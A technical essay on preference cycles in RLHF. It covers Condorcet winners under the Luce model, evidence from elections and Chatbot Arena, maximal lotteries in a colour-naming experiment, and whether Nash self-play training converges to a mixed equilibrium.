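where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. For three raters the exponent is 1 − 3/2, so the probability falls as 1/√n. For five raters it is −2/3, and for any even number it is −1.

A rough argument explains the rate for three raters. A response is the Condorcet winner only if no rival is above it on at least two raters' lists. Suppose a fraction u of the responses is above it on each list. If the lists are independent, about nu² rivals are above it on any two of them, so for the response to win, u can't be much larger than 1/√n. The chance that a given response ranks that high on all three lists is about (1/√n)³. Any of the n responses could do this, so the overall chance is about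 n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n. With equal weights, the constant multiplying 1/√n is about 2.8, so 10,000 responses have a Condorcet winner about 3% of the time.

Lisa Sauermann had already proved this rate for equally likely rankings and an odd number of raters in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022). Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights, which they describe as surprising. Even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, the chance that it is the Condorcet winner goes to zero. The result also holds if somewhat less than half of the raters rank the responses arbitrarily, provided that the others follow the model independently of them.

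### More raters bring the Condorcet winner back

These results hold the number of raters fixed while the number of responses goes to infinity. Reversing the order gives a different answer. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn rater prefers response i to response j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ),

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the number of responses stays fixed and the panel grows, the law of large numbers implies that the share of raters who prefer i to j approaches this probability. When the weights are all different, the response with the largest weight ends up beating every other, and the cycles disappear.

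So the population these raters come from belongs in the first row of the table of four cases, where Nash training and reward maximization collapse to the same response. The mixing that the theorem predicts comes from chance in which raters are selected for a small panel.

A favourite facing 10,000 rivals shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the favourite has 100 times the weight of each rival, so that a rater prefers it to any particular rival 99% of the time. We can calculate from the Luce model how often it is the Condorcet winner:

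| Raters on the panel | Chance that the favourite is the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 29% |
| 5 | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 99% |

With three raters, the favourite usually isn't a Condorcet winner, because two of the raters happen to prefer at least one of the 10,000 rivals. With seven raters, such chance majorities almost never occur.

When the population's preferences are close, it takes more raters to restore the Condorcet winner. If the favourite beats each of 99 alternatives by at least 55 to 45 in the population, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,800 raters are enough to make it the panel's Condorcet winner with 99% probability. If the weights are exactly equal, adding raters never reliably restores a Condorcet winner. The population is then evenly split on every pair, so every policy is an equilibrium for the population, and any cycle on a panel comes from sampling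 noise.

The limit of many responses is easy to confuse with the limit of many annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* summarizes the cycle theorem as if cycles became more likely "as the annotator pool grows", but in the theorem the number of responses grows. Most voting theory considers few candidates and many voters. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025), for example, fixes the number of candidates and lets the number of voters go to infinity. It applies its results to the Mallows model, among others, where voters' rankings scatter around a central ranking. By the law of large numbers, the option at the top of that ranking beats each of the others in a large enough electorate, so it is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of responses and annotators grow together. Boris Pittel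 studies that case in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025), but only for equally likely rankings.

### Which limit fits a language model

Liu and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that a language model has a finite number of raters and a potentially infinite number of responses. But the raters are normally a sample of the people whom developers want the model to serve. If the target is the preferences of millions of users, the relevant number of raters, m, is in the millions. When a policy mixes because three particular raters formed a cycle, the mixing is a result of chance in who was sampled.

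The theorem also depends on its assumption about the weights. Most possible token strings are gibberish. If the weights stay within fixed limits, each gibberish response has some minimum chance of beating a good answer in a rater's ranking, however many such responses there are. With enough of them, some will beat the good answer on a small panel. The theorem's upper bound also contains a factor that reaches 64 trillion for three raters when the largest weight is 100 times the smallest, so the bound is informative only when the number of responses is enormous.

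The model also treats responses as unrelated, although many are nearly identical. A thousand wordings of a curry recipe count as a thousand responses, and raters will barely distinguish them. Even a large panel could fail to produce a Condorcet winner, because the margins among the best wordings are tiny. The equilibrium would then be mixed, but might only mix different wordings of the same recipe.

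A larger panel removes only sampling noise, so the cycle in the dinner example would remain even with a billion raters in the same proportions. The Luce model cannot produce a cycle like this in a large population, because every rater draws from the same distribution and there are no groups with distinct tastes. It therefore leaves out disagreement between groups, which would be the strongest reason for a mixed policy.

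Errors in a trained preference model can also create or remove a Condorcet winner. Nash training still finds the Condorcet winner if the preference model distorts the raters' shares, as Shi and colleagues prove, as long as the model puts every pair on the correct side of 50%. In pairs close to 50%, even a small error can reverse the majority. Shi and colleagues also show that when there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium stays mixed under some changes to the game's payoffs, such as replacing the win probability with its log-odds.

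### Cycles are very rare in elections

Elections provide the best data on how often large groups have cyclic preferences. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election on average. They converted each respondent's ratings of up to nine parties or candidates, given on an 11-point scale, into a ranking. A ranking built from one person's ratings cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle would come from combining people's preferences.

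Among the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from its survey respondents, 74% of the samples gave a consistent order. The cycle disappeared when they applied survey weights to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked every group of three options within each election and found cycles in 5 of 8,099 groups, or 0.06%, about a hundredth of the 6% that Liu and colleagues found by drawing the shares at random.

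Barbaro and Kurella attribute the difference to ideology. Voters tend to dislike parties far from their own views, so they seldom rank the party in the middle last. This makes cycles unlikely even when margins are small. In the Dutch election of 2017, 342 respondents preferred the centre-left party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD. The VVD led the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last favoured both reversals, and they made up just 5% of the sample.

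In 93.4% of the survey's cases, the option with the highest Borda score was also the Condorcet winner. The Borda score adds up points for positions in voters' rankings. It orders options by average win rate, as Bradley-Terry scores do when raters compare every pair equally often. If raters judged responses as these voters judge parties, Nash training and reward maximization would both nearly always collapse to a single response, usually the same one.

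Cycles are more common in smaller groups. Andrew Myers, who runs a website for online polls, found them in 17% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The larger polls may have been about different subjects, but we would expect this decline if most of the cycles came from sampling noise.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) provides an extreme case. It treats measures of performance as voters and language models as candidates, using results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers tried every panel of three measures from a list of six, including accuracy, running time and the number of output tokens, and searched for three models that formed a cycle. They found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. This is close to the theorem's setting, with three voters and many options, and the search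 gave each subject many chances to produce a cycle.

### Human comparisons of language models

Voters choose among a few parties with well-known positions, and their preferences may be a poor guide to how people judge chatbot answers. Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two language models' answers, is closer to the training setting.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) built a table of win rates for selected models from these votes. GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, so it was a Condorcet winner, although the models as a whole did not fit a single consistent order. An equilibrium over those models would put all its probability on GPT-4.

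Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether scores could explain the votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C, so the log-odds around any loop add up to zero. From 57,477 comparisons, Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, measured by weighted squares. In 2,000 simulations in which the Bradley-Terry model was true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

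This is good evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't show that any majorities formed a cycle. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The log-odds around the loop don't add up to zero, yet A is a Condorcet winner. The departure from the model is also small, since the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison once Xing corrects for noise.

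Xing suggests that the pattern could come from limited attention, because raters notice some differences between answers more easily than others. In Xing's model, uneven attention can make a majority larger or smaller, but it can't reverse one unless raters also have another bias, such as favouring whichever answer they see first. Uneven attention alone would leave the Condorcet winner in place, and Nash training would still collapse to it. Uneven attention can still distort a reward model's ranking, however. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers and wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted scores put B first because B's advantage over C is especially easy to notice.

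The Chatbot Arena results compare whole models and pool votes from many users and prompts, whereas Nash training plays a separate game for each prompt. Pooling can create a cycle by combining prompts on which different models do well, and it can hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt. To measure how often the equilibrium should mix, researchers would need many raters to compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt. With only a few raters per prompt, they would find too many cycles, for the reasons above.

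### Cycles from a single inconsistent judge

Developers often replace human raters with a language model judge, which can produce cycles without any disagreement between people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests for this by asking a judge to compare each pair of answers from three models to the same instruction. If the judge prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, its preferences are inconsistent. The researchers chose groups of models so that the gaps in quality differed from group to group. One group was GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7% on a public leaderboard.

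*ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 shows significant inconsistency of this kind, and that earlier attempts to fix it with six prompt templates had limited success. To train more consistent judges, *ELSPR* identifies inconsistent preferences in their training data and cleans them up.

Cycles in a preference table can come from disagreement among consistent raters or from a single inconsistent judge, and the table alone doesn't show which. The equilibrium policy mixes in both cases if there is no Condorcet winner. Telling them apart requires data on which rater made each comparison, so that researchers can check each rater's choices for consistency. Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a consistent ranking, and they argue that real people's irrationality strengthens the case for modelling preferences directly. Direct modelling may help to predict what raters will choose, but it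 doesn't show that mixing protects minorities, because there is no minority to protect when the mixture comes from a single judge's contradictions.

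## The colour experiment: a language model trained towards a maximal lottery

Voting theorists call the equilibrium policy a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it in the 1960s as a way to combine voters' rankings, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues trained a small language model towards a maximal lottery and compared it with one trained by reward maximization. The models only had to name a colour, so we can work out what each method should produce and check it against the results.

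### From voting rule to training target

No other distribution beats a maximal lottery in expected majority margin. This margin is the share of voters who prefer an option drawn from the first distribution minus the share who prefer one drawn from the second, averaged over draws. The two shares add up to 1, so the margin is twice the win rate minus 1. This is double the margin in the earlier examples, which count only the excess over one half, but the doubling doesn't change the equilibrium. A maximal lottery's expected margin is never negative, so it wins at least half the time against every rival, as the equilibrium policy does.

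Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and extend it to raters who have no preference between two responses, by counting each such rater as half a vote for each response. Ordinary comparison data gives the same result if indifferent raters choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, developers have to shuffle the order of the responses.

Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered the rule, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Minimax Winner. The colour experiment uses their training algorithm.

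Kreweras's version depends only on which option wins each pair, while Fishburn's can also depend on the size of each majority. For the dinner prompt, Kreweras's version gives each dish a third of the output, because the three dishes form a cycle. If the sizes count, the curry gets 50%, the risotto 30% and the pizza 20%. Nash training uses win probabilities, so its target is the 50/30/20 split.

### Three consistency properties

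The theoretical case for maximal lotteries rests largely on three properties. The first is Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If three raters out of five rank blue above every other colour, the rule must return blue. The equilibrium policy has this property, as the proof for pure equilibria showed.

Population consistency requires that if two groups of raters separately produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too. Suppose developers ask the dinner question in two countries and get the 50-30-20 mixture in both. No rival beats that mixture more than half the time in either country, so none can do so in the pooled data. Swamy and colleagues point out that this property is useful to developers who reuse preference datasets.

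Kreweras's version fails this test. Suppose that in the second country 70% of raters prefer risotto to curry, 75% prefer curry to pizza and 55% prefer pizza to risotto. The preferences form a cycle in both countries, so his version gives each dish a probability of one third in both. But if we pool equal numbers of raters from each, 55% prefer risotto to curry and 60% prefer risotto to pizza, so risotto gets a probability of 1. Fishburn's version avoids the contradiction because it gives the two countries different lotteries.

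Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as voters might rank near-duplicates. Clone consistency requires that adding a clone of an option not change the probability of any option that isn't a clone of it. A stronger property, composition consistency, also requires the clones to divide their joint probability as the rule would if they were the only options.

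*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared nine voting methods, and only maximal lotteries had all three properties. Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, has only population consistency. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, two well-known methods that always choose a single winner, have the other two properties.

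Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved the stronger result that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Their theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options and covers only rules that respond continuously to voters' preferences and almost always choose a single lottery. They also proved that no rule can satisfy both consistency properties without randomizing. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the theorem from shares of a population to finite numbers of voters.

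The theorem is a good reason to choose maximal lotteries if one wants these properties, but none of the properties concerns how much of the output each group gets. Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite, gives each group's favourite a share of the output in proportion to the group's size. It satisfies population consistency and clone consistency, but not Condorcet consistency.

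The theorem also doesn't guarantee much variety. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, maximal lotteries mixed fewer than four options on average, even with as many as 30 to choose from. Random dictatorship gives every option some probability in almost every election. Brandl and colleagues consider the limited randomness an advantage, since people may object to leaving a decision to chance, whereas advocates of Nash training favour it because it mixes options.

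Brandl and colleagues think lotteries best suit decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. A chatbot makes a similarly repeated decision when it answers the same prompt thousands of times, although someone who asks only once gets a single draw.

### Paraphrases as clones

Clones are rare in elections but very common in text, where one answer can have thousands of wordings. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example with the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but in the Luce model with equal weights, it lowers the chance of "dog" from a half to a third.

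Paraphrases can also change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose the dinner model has several wordings of the curry recipe that raters like equally, and raters compare every pair of responses equally often. The Bradley-Terry scores then rank the responses in the same order as the average win rates below.

| Wordings of the curry recipe | Each curry wording | Risotto | Pizza | Highest reward |
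|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 57.5% | 45% | Risotto |
| 2 | 48.3% | 51.7% | 51.7% | Risotto and pizza tie |
| 3 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 55% | Pizza |

Pizza does well against curry, so it gains from every extra curry recipe. With three wordings of the curry recipe, reward maximization switches from always suggesting risotto to always suggesting pizza, although no rater has changed their mind about any dish. The equilibrium policy still suggests curry 50% of the time in total, risotto 30% and pizza 20%.

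In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward fitting is vulnerable to near-duplicates, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the dataset. They tested it on a single prompt, using language models to write and judge the answers. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the remedy depends on how developers choose to measure similarity.

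Clone consistency fixes the curry's total share but not how many wordings appear. If raters like the wordings equally, any division of the 50% among them is an equilibrium, including one where a single wording gets all of it. With a KL penalty, equally liked wordings keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If a majority prefers one wording to each of the others, that wording gets the whole 50% by composition consistency.

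Entropy, a common measure of how widely a distribution is spread, is therefore a poor guide to variety of content. A policy with the 50-30-20 mixture and one wording per dish has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while a policy that suggests only curry, but in a thousand equally likely wordings, has about 10 bits. To find out whether Nash training preserves different opinions, researchers would have to group the outputs by meaning before measuring their spread.

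Real paraphrases are seldom exact clones, because some raters will rank a third response between them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-clone can change a maximal lottery no matter how close the copy is. Suppose the only responses are a curry recipe and a pizza recipe, and 50.5% of raters prefer the curry. The lottery always gives curry. Now add a second pizza recipe that differs from the first by a word. If 50.5% prefer the new pizza recipe to the curry, and 50.5% prefer the old pizza recipe to the new one, the three form a cycle with equal margins. Each gets a third of the output, so pizza's share rises from zero to two thirds.

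The same thing happens with even smaller margins, but only when the dishes are nearly tied. If the curry led by five points and the new wording changed no comparison by more than one point, the curry would still beat both pizza recipes and get all the output.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studied three rules that exact clones cannot affect, including ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. With four or more candidates, approximate clones can change the winner under all three, however close they are to being exact. But in votes from Scottish local elections, figure skating competitions and small deliberating juries, Delemazure found that removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often the more alike they were.

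### Setting up the colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, in a version not trained to follow instructions. They asked it for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green, and supplied the beginning of the answer, so the model only had to add a colour.

The raters were synthetic. To make each comparison, the researchers drew two colours at random, drew a rater from a population with specified rankings, and recorded which colour that rater preferred. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons.

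For reward maximization, they trained a second copy of Gemma on the comparisons as a reward model. They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. For Nash training, they used the self-play preference optimization of Swamy and colleagues, in which the opponent is always the current model. In each round, the model produces several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. PPO then makes the answers with high rewards more likely.

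Self-play looked up the share of raters who preferred each colour in the dataset instead of using a learned preference model, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of preference model errors. Neither method had a KL penalty. The three possible answers were single words, so there were no paraphrases to handle, and the experiment can't show whether self-play finds the equilibrium among long responses.

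The researchers ran three tests.

| Raters' rankings | Reward maximization | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| The same raters, without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | Green, nearly always | Each colour about a third of the time |

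### Why reward maximization chose red

In the first test, three of the five raters put blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner. The reward-trained model chose red because reward fitting ranks responses by Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

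Red has a Borda score of 7, because all five raters prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Three raters prefer blue to red and three prefer blue to green, so blue's score is 6. Green scores 2, from the two raters who prefer it to blue. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put red about 0.3 above blue, which implies that 58% of raters prefer red to blue, although only 40% do.

The missing KL penalty doesn't explain this result. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Munos and colleagues used for their RLHF baseline, a gap of 0.3 would still make red more than 400 times as likely as blue if the two started out equally likely.

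The choice of comparisons matters much more. Red's lead comes entirely from its unanimous wins over green, and red has the higher score only when green makes up more than 20% of the candidates for comparison. In the experiment, green made up a third. If the researchers had drawn green half as often, reward maximization should have returned blue.

Reducing each comparison to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model would also have changed the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers do this. Reward fitting then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so the reward model would have put blue first. The first test therefore shows a weakness of fitting scores to individual votes, and in this case developers can avoid it without Nash training.

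It is also debatable whether red is the wrong answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat it as a failure because it overrides the majority. But red is the first choice of two raters and the second choice of the other three, while blue is the last choice of two. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours compromises that no group strongly opposes, and mention the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

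The result counts against the claim about minorities. Reward maximization nearly always produced red, the first choice of 40% of raters, while self-play nearly always produced those raters' last choice.

### Removing green

Removing green from the prompt and the data made the reward-trained model switch from red to blue, while the self-play model kept choosing blue. With only two colours, blue's Borda score is 3 and red's is 2.

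Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the choice between red and blue should depend only on how raters rank those two. *RLHF and IIA* uses the same term for a different property, in which the relative odds of two messages stay the same whatever other messages are available. That is why Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize RLHF for violating independence of irrelevant alternatives, while *RLHF and IIA* criticizes RLHF for assuming it.

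The test is easy for a maximal lottery for two reasons. First, green is a clone of red because every rater ranks the two colours next to each other, even though they are unrelated in meaning. Second, the lottery never returned green. Removing a response with zero probability only takes away a possible rival, so the lottery remains unbeaten.

Adding a response is different, because it can complete a cycle and change the odds between the other responses, as y₃ did in Munos and colleagues' example. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence "in a probabilistic sense". That phrase refers to a theorem about how a group ranks whole lotteries, and doesn't mean that the probabilities of red and blue stay the same when another colour becomes available.

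### The cycle

In the third test, two of the three raters prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue and two prefer blue to red. All the margins are equal, so the equilibrium gives each colour a probability of one third, which is roughly what self-play produced. The colours' Borda scores are also equal, so the reward model should have scored them equally. But small errors put green slightly ahead, and PPO without a KL penalty then trained the model to choose green almost every time.

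The missing KL penalty matters here. With 2,048 comparisons from an evenly split population, we would expect sampling error to produce gaps of about 0.06 between the colours' scores. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a gap that size would make one colour about three times as likely as another if they started out equally likely, so the reward-trained model would have produced an uneven mixture of colours.

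Other parts of the setup also helped self-play produce a mix of colours. The researchers increased its entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading out probability, and made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours. Their published algorithm also returns an average of all the policies from training, and Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee for that average. Self-play still settled on blue in the first test despite these measures, because the raters' preferences strongly favoured one colour. In an evenly balanced cycle, however, the entropy bonus pushes towards the same even split as the equilibrium, so an even split is weak evidence that the model found the equilibrium.

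An uneven cycle would distinguish between the two explanations. With the dinner raters' preferences, a model that had learned the equilibrium would give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while one that merely spread out its probability would stay closer to a third each. It would also better test the claim about minorities. When three equal groups each see their favourite a third of the time, the result looks like proportional representation, but the same method almost never produced the favourite of a 40% group once a majority agreed on blue.

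## Training on a preference cycle: whether the final model plays the mixture

The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that training will find it. When raters' preferences form a cycle, a common form of self-play moves away from the equilibrium even with perfect information about the raters. So whether a deployed model mixes its responses depends on the training algorithm as well as the raters.

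### One step of self-play

Suppose there are three responses, and two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The margins are equal, so the equilibrium gives each response a third of the output. Each training step measures how often each response beats the current policy, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)),

where η is the step size. Game theorists call this the multiplicative weights update. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, point out that developers perform the same update when they run IPO repeatedly, drawing both responses in each comparison from the current model and penalizing distance from that model.

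Here is one step with η = 3, starting from a policy that gives A half the time, B 30% and C 20%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.533 |
| exp(3 × win rate) | 4.71 | 3.86 | 4.95 |
| Probability × exponential | 2.356 | 1.157 | 0.991 |
| New probability (after dividing by the sum, 4.504) | 0.523 | 0.257 | 0.220 |

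A already had more than its equilibrium share, but it grows further because it beats B more often than it loses to C. C grows proportionally faster because it beats A. If we keep applying the update, C overtakes A, then B overtakes C, and then A overtakes B. The table shows the steps at which each response peaks.

| Step | A | B | C | Best win rate of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53% |
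| 2 | 53% | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| 10 | 19% | 23% | 59% | 57% |
| 18 | 18% | 66% | 16% | 58% |
| 27 | 73% | 12% | 16% | 60% |

Each peak is higher than the last. With the same raters, a developer would deploy a model that mostly gives C if they stopped training at step 10, or mostly B if they stopped at step 18.

### Why the policy never gets closer

The product of the three probabilities shows that this isn't an accident of the starting point. Let Z be the sum we divided by, which is the average of exp(η × win rate) under the current policy. One step changes the product as follows:

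new product = old product × exp(η × sum of the three win rates) / Z³.

Against any single response, the three responses win 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 of the time, so their win rates against any policy sum to 3/2. The numerator is therefore exp(3η/2).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average win rate under the current policy is the policy's win rate against itself, which is one half. So Z is at least exp(η/2), Z³ is at least exp(3η/2), and the product cannot rise. In the worked step it falls from 0.0300 to 0.0296.

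The product of the three probabilities is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/27. The KL divergence of the policy from the equilibrium is −log 3 − ⅓ log(product), and since the product never rises, the policy never gets closer by this measure. If all three probabilities are positive, the product stays the same only when the three win rates are equal, which happens only at the equilibrium. From any other starting point with all three probabilities positive, the product keeps falling towards zero, so late in training at least one response has a probability near zero.

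Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the policy's distance from it by about √(1 + η²/108). At η = 3, one trip around the cycle takes about 22 steps and multiplies the distance by 2.4. At η = 0.3, it takes about 218 steps and multiplies the distance by 1.09.

*On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) credits Bailey and Piliouras with discovering in 2018 that multiplicative weights drifts towards the boundary in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this instability for repeated IPO on any cycle of three with equal margins. Repeated IPO spirals faster when the margins are larger.

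### The average and the last checkpoint

The average of the policies is much harder to beat than the individual policies. In the example, the 27 policies before step 27 average 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, and no rival beats that average more than 51% of the time. The policy at step 27 gives A 73% of the time and loses to C 60% of the time.

The update rule explains the difference. Over T steps, the log ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by ηT times the difference between their average win rates. A response's win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, so its average win rate against the successive policies equals its win rate against the average policy. As long as the log ratio grows more slowly than T, the difference between the two win rates shrinks to zero. All three responses then do equally well against the average policy, as they must at a fully mixed equilibrium. Munos and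 colleagues note that with well-chosen step sizes, the error of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random to write each response. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues say this requires serving all the models at once, and that they know of no one who has done it. Averaging the models' parameters leaves only one model to serve, but gives a different policy because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its parameters.

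Munos and colleagues tried parameter averaging in their summarization experiments. The judge model chose the averaged model's summaries over the last checkpoint's 66% of the time in one configuration and 48% in another. A developer could also train a new model to imitate responses drawn from all the checkpoints, but this would add a training run and some imitation error. In practice developers deploy a single checkpoint, so users can't infer from a guarantee about the average which mixture they will get.

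### A pull towards a reference model

A KL penalty can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. With a penalty coefficient β, the update becomes

log new π(y) = (1 − ηβ) · log π(y) + ηβ · log π_ref(y) + η · P(y ≻ π) + constant.

If the reference model gives the three responses equally often, each step near the equilibrium now multiplies the distance from it by about √((1 − ηβ)² + η²/108). A penalty therefore stabilizes training only if the steps are small enough. At η = 3, this factor is below 1 only if β is above about 0.014. With the penalty of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for Nash training, the policy would still spiral outwards at a step size of 3, but inwards at any step size below about 1.7.

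Nash-MD, introduced by Munos and colleagues, applies the pull slightly differently. It first blends the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities, then updates the blend using win rates against the blend. If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence between the policy and its target after T steps is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself converges, so there is no need to store earlier ones. The bound is loose when the penalty is small. At β = 0.008, it takes about 1.25 million steps to guarantee a divergence below 0.1.

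The training target is the equilibrium of the penalized game, which is closer to the reference model than the original equilibrium is. A rival can therefore still beat the final policy more than half the time. Weakening the penalty moves the target closer to the original equilibrium but makes training more sensitive to noise. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) propose a method that takes a trial step, then uses win rates against the trial policy to compute the real step. It converges quickly to the penalized equilibrium, but noise in the estimated win rates leaves an error proportional to the noise variance divided by ηβ², where η is the step size and β is the penalty strength. Halving the penalty at the same step size therefore quadruples the error.

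### Moving the reference to reach the original equilibrium

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) remove the bias by repeatedly finding the equilibrium of the penalized game and making that policy the new reference. They prove that each round brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the original game. If a round returns the reference policy unchanged, the penalty's gradient is zero there, so that policy is already an equilibrium of the original game.

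This works because the penalized equilibrium satisfies the same formula as a self-play step of size 1/β from the reference, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, an ordinary self-play step of size 10 multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by 1.39, while solving the penalized game divides it by the same factor.

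Chen, He and colleagues prove that replacing the reference after every update always makes this kind of cycle unstable, because the pull toward the reference vanishes before it can have any effect. Wang and colleagues instead replace it after a preset number of steps, since it is hard to tell when a language model has reached the penalized equilibrium.

More seriously, the practical version freezes the opponent along with the reference. The exact solution against a fixed opponent is the ordinary self-play step of size 1/β, and stopping early only makes the step smaller. This version would spiral outwards on the three-response cycle, so the convergence theorem doesn't carry over to it.

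*COMAL* also moves the reference, but it keeps updating the opponent while it solves each penalized game. Its theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant of the basic update that needs no penalty and uses recent win rates to predict the next ones. Under the same kind of assumption, they prove that its last policy converges to the original equilibrium exponentially fast after an initial period.

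Language models rarely meet this assumption because they give some probability to almost any string, including nonsense that loses to every sensible answer. For the dinner prompt, adding plain rice as a fourth possible answer alongside curry, risotto and pizza would be enough to violate it.

### Turning the average into the last policy

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to turn an algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose latest policy converges. In outline, the new algorithm plays the running average of the existing algorithm's policies. The existing algorithm still needs each response's win rate against the opponent's latest unaveraged policy. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, this is a weighted difference of the win rates against the opponent's last two averages.

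With exact win rates, the error shrinks in proportion to log(d)/T, where d is the number of possible responses and T is the number of steps. If the players see only the results of sampled actions, the error shrinks roughly as (d/T)^(1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many steps instead of twice as many. The dependence on d is an even bigger problem for language models. For 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log(d) is about 1,080, which is manageable, but d^(1/5) is about 10⁹⁴.

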